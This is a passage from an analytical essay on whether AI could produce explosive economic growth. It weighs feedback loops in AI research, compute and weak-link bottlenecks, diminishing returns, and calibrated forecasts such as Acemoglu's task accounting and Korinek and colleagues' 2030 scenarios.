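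The 13 percent threshold is low mainly because of chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.3 points. It depends on chip research continuing its extraordinary record, even as engineers approach the limits of current chip designs. If r for chips fell to 1, the threshold in the simplified version would rise to about 30 percent. The threshold also applies to every sector at once. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research work by August 2026 with only high-level supervision. That share in software research alone contributes 0.36 to a total that has to exceed 1.

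Growth also rises very unevenly on the way to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks would only double the economy's steady growth rate, while automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. If the loops are only just strong enough to pass the threshold, output can still take many decades to reach infinity.

Their best-known result is a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Automating that 5 percent matters most if software progress falls just short of accelerating on its own. With the r of 0.96 from OpenAI's data, progress would eventually slow down if only software research were fully automated, but the other sectors add about 0.3 in the simplified version and raise the total to 1.25.

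Several assumptions produce the six years:

- AI already does all software research, so the simulation leaves out however long it takes to reach that point.
- Returns to research stay at their historical values while technology improves far beyond anything in the data.
- Tasks combine in such a way that a growing amount of AI work can always make up for a fixed amount of human work. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1.
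- Better technology feeds back into research without a fixed minimum delay, since such a delay would rule out a singularity.

Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and consider the third assumption unrealistic. They show that explosive growth is possible despite weak links between tasks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Anton Korinek, one of the four authors, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

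### Experiments need chips

AI researchers may think of a million new training methods, but they have to run experiments to find out which ones work. Experiments need chips, and the stock of chips is fixed in an explosion driven by software alone. This limit is the most direct objection to such an explosion. The substitution L = cA omits it by treating a thousand times as many researchers as a thousand times as much research.

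Ho and Whitfill correct for this by letting research effort depend on computing power K as well as on labour:

effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

Additional AI researchers now increase only the second factor, so their effective r is a third of the original. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1. The central value of 1.39 becomes 0.46, so an explosion on fixed hardware is impossible.

But a loop that fizzles out can still have a large effect first. Chan and colleagues expect automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI. In the equation above, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold. With λ = 1.40, software progress immediately becomes 25 times as fast. It then slows down, and returns to its original pace when software is about 380 times as efficient as before. If software efficiency was doubling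 every 4.5 months at the start, this takes about a year instead of more than three. With λ = 1 and the same r, the initial speed-up is tenfold and the same progress takes 15 months. (Both figures ignore the chips that the AI researchers themselves would occupy.)

The bottleneck could also be tighter. In the formula above, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, it cannot, and research speed has a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, uses the formula

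effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The equal weights are an illustration. A negative ρ means an elasticity below 1. In that case, as L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and effort approaches 2^(−1/ρ) times K. With ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. With an elasticity of 0.5, they could only double it.

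A 30-fold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into four months, while a doubling would hardly count as an explosion. The strength of the objection therefore depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. When they accounted for the fact that realistic experiments need more computing power as the most advanced models grow, adding more of one input achieved almost nothing without more of the other. Data from four companies over at most 11 years are too little to decide between the two models.

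Defenders of the software explosion point out that computing power per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude without a shortage of either input halting research. That is hard to reconcile with a very low elasticity. AI researchers could also design more informative experiments, and more efficient software would let the same chips run more of them. These replies are persuasive for small experiments but weaker if a method has to be tested on a model as large as the best existing one, because methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones.

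Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the matter with experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Another experiment could test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. A computing bottleneck would matter less if AI also improved chips, because researchers would then have more computing power for experiments.

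### Research that cannot run in parallel

The idea equation doesn't limit how many researchers can work at the same time, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in no time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. This model is more realistic, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

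Training is the most obvious source of delay. If a new model takes three months to train, AI researchers have to work with the old one in the meantime. This sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which rules out a singularity but still allows very fast growth.

A company could shorten the wait by using efficiency gains to train faster. With software ten times as efficient, a three-month training run takes about nine days. But if the whole gain goes into speed, the new model is no more capable than the old one. The company could also split the gain and train a somewhat better model in somewhat less time. So the need for training slows the explosion but doesn't have to stop it. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model or cheaper ways to run it, also need no new training run.

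### Steeper diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find, and that an explosion would have to overcome this over many rounds of improvement, with even a slight slowdown in each round adding up. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

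The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that alone is not an objection. A process with β = 1.01 can accelerate indefinitely if λ is 1.40. A more serious objection is that β itself might rise, because researchers use up the best ideas in a whole approach and not just the easiest next step. Past data cannot rule this out, since they cover only the part of the approach that people have already explored.

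A small increase in β is enough to turn an explosion into a temporary surge. Suppose β starts at 1.01 and rises by 0.1 with each tenfold improvement in software. Growth stops accelerating when β reaches 1.40, at which point software is about 8,000 times as efficient as at the start. With the same starting pace as before, this happens after 21 months, several months after the original model reaches infinity. By then, progress is less than six times as fast as at the start.

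Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill agree that r must eventually drop below 1 and describe accelerating growth as always one part of an S-curve. The disagreement is about how much progress is possible before that happens. Thorstad thinks anyone predicting an explosion must give strong evidence that returns will hold up for long enough. This seems right for a singularity or a millionfold improvement. But an 8,000-fold gain in efficiency within two years would still be a drastic change, and it could happen even if returns got steadily worse.

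There is little direct evidence about whether returns are already getting worse. The AI evaluation group METR found no strong diminishing returns so far, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

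## How the slowest tasks hold growth back

A shortage of chips can slow research no matter how many AI researchers there are, and a similar shortage can slow a whole economy. Almost every product takes many tasks to make. If one task can't stand in for another, the slowest, which economists call a weak link, limits the result. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares this to a car in which only some parts could handle 300 miles an hour. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the population model, also built a theory of economic development on weak links and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

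Weak links also exist within a single job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones pointed out in a May 2026 talk that there are now more of them, and they earn more. His explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could take over every task in their job.

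### Baumol's cost disease

An economy's weak links matter more over time because they take up a growing share of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care. Factories improve by 10 percent a year, care doesn't improve at all, and nobody changes jobs. Output grows by 5 percent a year at first. But goods get cheaper, and if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, people don't buy enough extra goods to make up for the lower prices. After ten years, goods account for only 28 percent of spending, and output grows by 2.8 percent a year. After 20 years it grows by 1.3 percent, and after 50 years by less than 0.1 percent. The economy never doubles, even though factories keep improving.

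This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Care becomes expensive even though nobody gets worse at it, because care homes have to pay enough to keep staff from leaving for better-paid work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied Baumol's cost disease to AI. They found conditions under which an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow at a steady rate, with capital earning well under 100 percent of income. The cost disease can also prevent explosive growth if AI automates research. They concluded that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

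### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and changed nothing else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much richer the economy would be. (This is Charles Jones again, with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti.) If those tasks account for a share s of the economy today, output rises by the factor

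(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to check, because it works like a job with successive stages. If one of three equally long stages becomes instantaneous, the job takes two thirds as long, so people can do it 1.5 times as often, which matches the formula. At lower values of σ the gain is smaller. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite for any s, and the simulation that reached a singularity within six years used that value.

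Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third for cognitive work, which is half of what labour earns.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Software, with freed resources reused | +2.9% | +4.1% | +8.4% |
| Cognitive work, with freed resources reused | +78% | +125% | +406% |

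The first two rows use Jones and Tonetti's formula, which holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing to output elsewhere. In the last two rows, these people and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as productive as those already there. This multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s).

The 19 percent figure is low partly because much of the workforce ends up idle. The truth is probably somewhere between the two versions, since a former accountant can learn to install wiring but may never be as good at it as an electrician. In a later article, Charles Jones supposes that AI takes over half of the economy's inputs, and according to Conversable Economist, GDP again rises by only 19 percent. That matches the formula with σ = 0.2. If the freed resources were fully reused, the gain would be 138 percent.

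All these gains are one-off increases in the level of output. They say nothing about how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

### How low is σ?

The gain from infinite cognitive work is about 12 times as large at σ = 0.75 as at σ = 0.3, but no one has measured σ between tasks directly. Economists have instead estimated how easily capital can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 from a review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from one recent paper and 0.5 to 0.7 from another.

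Jones and Tonetti regard these numbers as upper limits on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms can use more of what machines already make, and they can also hand more tasks over to machines. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, but σ includes only the first, so Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3. By July 2026 they had lowered it to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

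Computers provide separate evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. We would expect this if σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.7.

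I expect σ to be higher over long periods than over short ones, as it is for energy, because firms can redesign a process to avoid a slow step. The model can't represent this because its list of tasks is fixed and every task is essential.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker doesn't. They doubt, for example, that today's college graduates would be much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

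Jones and Tonetti mainly use official statistics on US private business from 1950 to 2023. These statistics don't show which tasks machines do, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. According to these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

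A further assumption is that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. It rests on Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

With σ = 0.3, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task. TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that almost all income would have gone to labour, and further improvements to the machines would have added little to growth.

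The losses are smaller for single industries, partly because the data for most of them start only in 1987. Freezing automation in that year would have eliminated at least 20 percent of TFP growth in computers, 50 percent in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles. Freezing it in 1950 would have eliminated at least 28 percent in agriculture.

The robustness table shows which assumptions matter most. For private business it gives:

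| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' minimum lead over people, in points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Minimum share of TFP growth lost | 57% | 87% | 134% | No figure |

A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen. Automation accounts for most of the growth at all three values of σ. But if the AI tool overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti don't report the lost growth for this case, but their method would put the minimum close to zero.

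So the 87 percent depends heavily on an AI model's guesses about how much of each task machines did decades ago. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the guesses vary. Their estimates have already changed. In a January 2026 draft, they put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, and in March they put it at 3 or more across all sectors. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at "around half."

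### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output again.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth speeds up slowly, from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Charles Jones gives slightly higher numbers in the slides for his May talk.

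In the very long run, growth in this simulation becomes much faster, at a rate that depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at 0.95. If population grows by 1 percent a year, growth eventually approaches 19 percent. At a feedback strength of 0.9 it would approach 9 percent, and at 1 or above it would explode. The data aren't precise enough to show which value is right. In a rougher version of the calculation, raising the yearly automation rate from 1.7 to 1.8 percent is enough to make growth explode.

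In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, growth in this scenario reaches 13 percent, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

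Even with weak links, growth still explodes in an economy that improves like the computer industry, though readers could easily take the paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, to mean that it doesn't. With a feedback strength of about 2, one might expect the explosion to come quickly, but weak links delay it by decades.

The date of 2060 depends on the simulation's starting assumptions and isn't a forecast. The simulation starts around 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, roughly twice the actual US trend, and takes about 40 years to reach infinity. If the whole economy didn't begin to improve like the computer industry until 2026, the same path would end in the mid-2060s.

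Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes in both simulations. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti run both cases because past data can't show which is right, and when the simulation follows historical patterns, the two paths look alike for decades.

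### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to an earlier draft of the paper. He considers it a very reasonable account of past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

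Coey first suggests that inventors can direct their research at the bottlenecks, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in the same proportion. The cost disease gives inventors a strong reason to do this, since a task that takes up most of the economy's spending offers the largest reward to anyone who can automate it. This is a good objection to the model. But care and teaching have been getting relatively more expensive for a long time, and the reward alone hasn't stopped that, so the objection answers the worry about bottlenecks only if AI can do things that earlier machines could not.

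He would also add digital workers to the model, meaning AI systems that can do a task in place of a person. An economy could invest in more of them as it does in machines, so slow growth in human labour would matter much less. However, digital workers relieve a bottleneck only if they can do the task that causes it, and some tasks, such as rewiring a house, can't be done by a software agent.

The past may also be a poor guide to the model's parameters. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, in line with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Coey argues that AI could raise λ by helping scientists choose better experiments, and lower β by helping them find and combine earlier work. The same doubt applies to σ, which he doesn't mention. All the estimates come from economies where machines could not do most of the tasks left to people. The model also treats all ideas alike, so AI that improves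 AI has no special role.

Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and quotes the saying that "it takes a model to beat a model."

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects much faster automation. He thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030, and growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Some jobs, such as caring for people with dementia or playing professional sport, might stay hard to automate without slowing industrial expansion.

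The model supports part of this argument. As long as capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows by roughly

0.5% + x/(1−σ)

a year, where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation raises income here because people concentrate on fewer tasks. For growth of 30 percent a year, the share of tasks left to people would have to halve every 3.4 years if σ is 0.2, every 3.8 years if it is 0.3 and every 5.4 years if it is 0.5. Between 1950 and 2023 it took about 40 years to halve. So the disagreement about growth depends far more on the speed of automation than on which of these values of σ is right.

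A large boom is possible even if a few weak links are permanent. With σ = 0.3, if people's share of tasks halved every 3.8 years, it would fall from 19 percent to 3 percent in about a decade. If automation stopped there, income per person could reach about 18 times today's level before growth fell back to the rate at which people improve.

The weakest part of Bayesian Investor's argument is the step from cognitive to physical work. He bases his dates partly on the growing length of computer tasks AI can complete, and simply claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks. He considers robot hardware a matter of ordinary engineering, but that can still take years. Epoch AI's figures imply that building the first 100 million humanoid robots would take more than a decade. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's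 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

### Bottlenecks inside research

If AI speeds up research enough, it could remove weak links elsewhere, but research has weak links of its own. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones calculates how much faster a field would advance with AI on a fixed budget. The speedup depends on how many of the field's tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

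In Benjamin Jones's main example, bottlenecks are equivalent to σ = 0.5, and machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending, about the actual US share. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. This is more than the 1.5 given by the formula for the whole economy, because Jones lets researchers move the money they save to the remaining tasks. If AI can do only half of the machines' work, because microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators do the rest, even infinite intelligence would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

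AI gains much more by taking over tasks that people do now. With infinitely capable machines, the speed-up is

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. That requires automating about half of all human research tasks, however capable the AI is. Beyond this point, the more tasks are automated, the less productive the machines need to be. If 60 percent of tasks are automated, machines have to become 100 times as productive as they are now, but if 80 percent are automated, they only have to become ten times as productive.

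He applies this to Dario Amodei's image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." If more than half of the human tasks in a field can't happen inside a computer, millions of geniuses wouldn't speed the field up tenfold. Pure mathematics and software design could advance enormously because they consist almost entirely of thinking. Drug development and particle physics might gain much less because they need many experiments.

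The evidence on bottlenecks is better for research than for the economy as a whole. In a 2019 study, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones looked at hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with a median equivalent to σ = 0.5. But they compared teams of different people, and machines and people may not combine in the same way. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, and that progress in economics has not sped up by anything like as much.

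These results describe the immediate speed-up, with the budget and the state of knowledge held fixed. Some of the gain wears off as ideas get harder to find. But a field that made far more progress per dollar might attract more money, which would add to the gain.

### What people go on paying for

A slow task doesn't always hold back growth. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which output needs to keep expanding, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. String quartets, for example, are supplementary because factories can operate without them. But GDP measures what people pay for, so if people spend most of their money on string quartets, building more factories has little effect on GDP.

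Because the slowest tasks can hold growth back, one of the five assumptions that Moll and Imas consider necessary for double-digit growth is that people keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. They list several kinds of spending that could break this assumption, including spending on messy jobs that AI can't fully take over, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and "relational goods."

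Relational goods are those whose value to the customer depends partly on a human providing them. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects people to spend a growing share of their income on these goods once machines have met their basic needs. He compares this to the move of 40 percent of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Better AI doesn't remove this kind of bottleneck, because even a perfect machine can't supply the human involvement that customers want.

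How much slow-growing goods and services hold back GDP growth depends on their share of spending. Suppose output of human services and scarce goods grows by 1 percent a year and output of everything else grows by 30 percent. If people spend 30 percent of their money on the slow group, GDP grows by about 21 percent a year. If they spend 80 percent on it, GDP grows by less than 7 percent a year, even though output of everything else still doubles every 2.6 years.

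Nobody knows how far spending would shift toward human-made goods. People pay more for live concerts than for recordings, but they listen to recordings most of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply to this objection was that output could still rise about eightfold. But at 30 percent a year that would take only eight years, so the preference for human-made goods could cut an explosion short. Scarce land poses a similar problem, because AI can't make more beachfront and richer buyers would mostly bid up its price.

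Double-digit growth would also need buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it, another condition that Moll and Imas list. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, describes one way this condition could fail. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, so the consumer market shrinks relative to the economy. If companies develop AI to sell to consumers, the return on innovation falls just as automation speeds up. This would matter less if AI's customers were mostly other businesses, which buy more when investment is high.

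The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) argues more broadly that almost all economic studies of AI look at how much more we could produce, and few address what the extra output would be for. An economy ten times as productive at writing software needs customers who want ten times as much software, or new products instead.

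## What calibrated models project for the next decade

The effect of weak links and missing customers over the next ten years depends on how much work AI does by then. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect over that period multiply how many tasks it affects by how often firms use it for them and how much it saves. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting." In the studies they cite, estimates of the extra growth in labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year.

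### One formula, two answers

If a task accounts for 5 percent of the economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy saves 1 percent of its costs, and TFP rises by about 1 percent. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics that is accurate for small changes and less so for large ones. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to estimate the TFP gain from AI over ten years:

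TFP gain = exposed share × adopted share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The adopted share is the fraction of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within the decade. The labour share is included because AI saves only on labour costs.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula. An online calculator, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists both sets:

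| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Adopted share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, which is 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. (Shenk's figure for the same forecast was slightly higher, at 0.71 percent over the decade.) Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, which is 6.8 percent over the decade, or about 0.7 points a year. The first two inputs account for most of the tenfold gap. Multiplied together, they give the share of the economy's work that AI does after ten years, which is less than 5 percent in Acemoglu's estimate and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's.

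Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high. As Shenk summarises the argument, AI learns quickly where success is easy to measure, as in computing a tax return, but can only imitate an average person when diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate. Aghion and Bunel get a higher figure than their task-based one by another method. If AI follows the pattern of past technological revolutions, they estimate, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, which falls between the two task-based results.

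An older estimate, which *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) attributes to Baily and colleagues, multiplies a 30 percent productivity gain by cognitive work's 60 percent share of the economy to get a gain of 18 percent over ten years. The estimate doesn't account separately for adoption, so the 30 percent has to be the average gain across all cognitive workers, including those who barely use AI.

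The formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, every firm adopted it and labour costs fell to zero, the gain with Aghion and Bunel's labour share would be only 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. Anyone who expects a feedback loop therefore has reason to object to the formula itself, not only to the numbers. The numbers are also out of date, since both papers are from 2024 and describe the chatbots of that time.

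### From AI capability to output and jobs

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger model of the US economy around the same multiplication, covering the years to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. Charles Jones, a co-author, is also known for work on weak links, which points to slow gains.

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as one contract review. AI affects a growing share of tasks, and people use it for a growing share of the instances. Each time, AI either helps a worker or does the job alone. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers.

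| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | | 50 | 25 | 0 |

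The 14 percent comes from records of how people used Anthropic's Claude at work in late 2025, with tasks counted at half weight if Claude only assisted. If it is roughly right, Acemoglu's exposed share of 20 percent for a whole decade already looks low. The 10 percent is a rougher judgement. About 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but most used it for few tasks and only some of the time.

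In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work, which is almost half of today's cognitive work. Total factor productivity rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 14 percent, where 0.6 is labour's share of income, 0.3 is the share of work done by AI and 0.8 is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain. The exact solution is 13.4 percent.

| Result for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
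| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
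| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because automated work needs machines, and investors fund them. In the substantial scenario, extra capital accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 8 percent increase in GDP. Nobody knows how readily investors would supply this capital. If they respond weakly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9 percent lower. If they supply as much as is needed without a higher return, GDP is 43 percent higher and the average wage is 30 percent higher.

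Unemployment rises because AI displaces cognitive workers faster than they can move into other occupations, where demand for workers grows. An accountant is less likely to find work as an electrician than an experienced electrician is, and in the two faster scenarios such a switch is harder than it has been in the past. Unemployment also rises because wages adjust slowly. In the extreme scenario, 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030. If their wages adjusted immediately, their unemployment rate would be barely higher than usual, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI.

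### An acceleration that comes from the inputs

The three scenarios start from the same level of AI use and diverge mostly after 2027. To reach the 2030 values, the combined effect of reach, use and gain per task has to grow almost threefold in the modest scenario, 11-fold in the substantial one and 38-fold in the extreme one within three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues assume these paths, so the jump from 2 to 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario results from assuming very fast automation and isn't evidence that automation will be fast.

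Feedback from research adds almost nothing to the projected growth. A richer economy spends more on research, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. The model can't produce a singularity because it doesn't let new ideas improve AI. Korinek and colleagues consider their estimate of the research effect a lower bound and treat any self-improvement of AI as part of the assumed gains per task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

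Growth of 15 percent would not last under these assumptions either. The shares of tasks and instances follow S-curves, and AI can do at most the 62 percent of work that is cognitive. If the extreme scenario's curves continued, AI would take over 13 percent of all work during 2029, 12 percent during 2030 and 9 percent during 2031. Growth would have to slow soon afterwards unless AI also took over physical work. Korinek and colleagues end their projections at 2030 largely because they leave out robots.

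Some reviewers of a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. They ran the answers through the model rather than asking respondents to forecast growth.

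The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with growth of 5.3 percent and GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. Opinions vary widely. While 39 percent of respondents expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40 percent say it never will be. About 30 percent expect AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expect it to at least halve the time.

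These results are weaker evidence than you would expect from the sample size. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed to run the model, and 12 percent of respondents believe that AI can already make Nobel-level discoveries as well as a professional can. Korinek and colleagues used values from the substantial scenario for everything the survey didn't cover, such as how many new tasks AI creates for people, and this probably pulls the results towards that scenario.

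### The extreme scenario at the IMF

The $44 trillion economy that Jack Clark described at the IMF meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 is the extreme scenario, in which GDP is $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices. GDP is $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $34.1 trillion in the modest one.

Clark's reasons for taking the figure seriously don't match the model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), he argued that better AI could open up new industries, inventions and scientific breakthroughs. But research adds almost nothing to the $44.4 trillion, which comes from cheaper cognitive work and the capital that goes with it. He also suggested that AI could create new categories of jobs, whereas the extreme scenario assumes it creates no new tasks for people and ends with 12 percent unemployment. Inventions and new jobs might well appear,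 but the model doesn't estimate what they would add.

In September Clark had drawn a different lesson from the same scenario. Growth that fast would bring in a lot of tax revenue, and he told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that policymakers should "get ready to spend." His lesson fits the model better, because in the extreme scenario owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income, and a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI.

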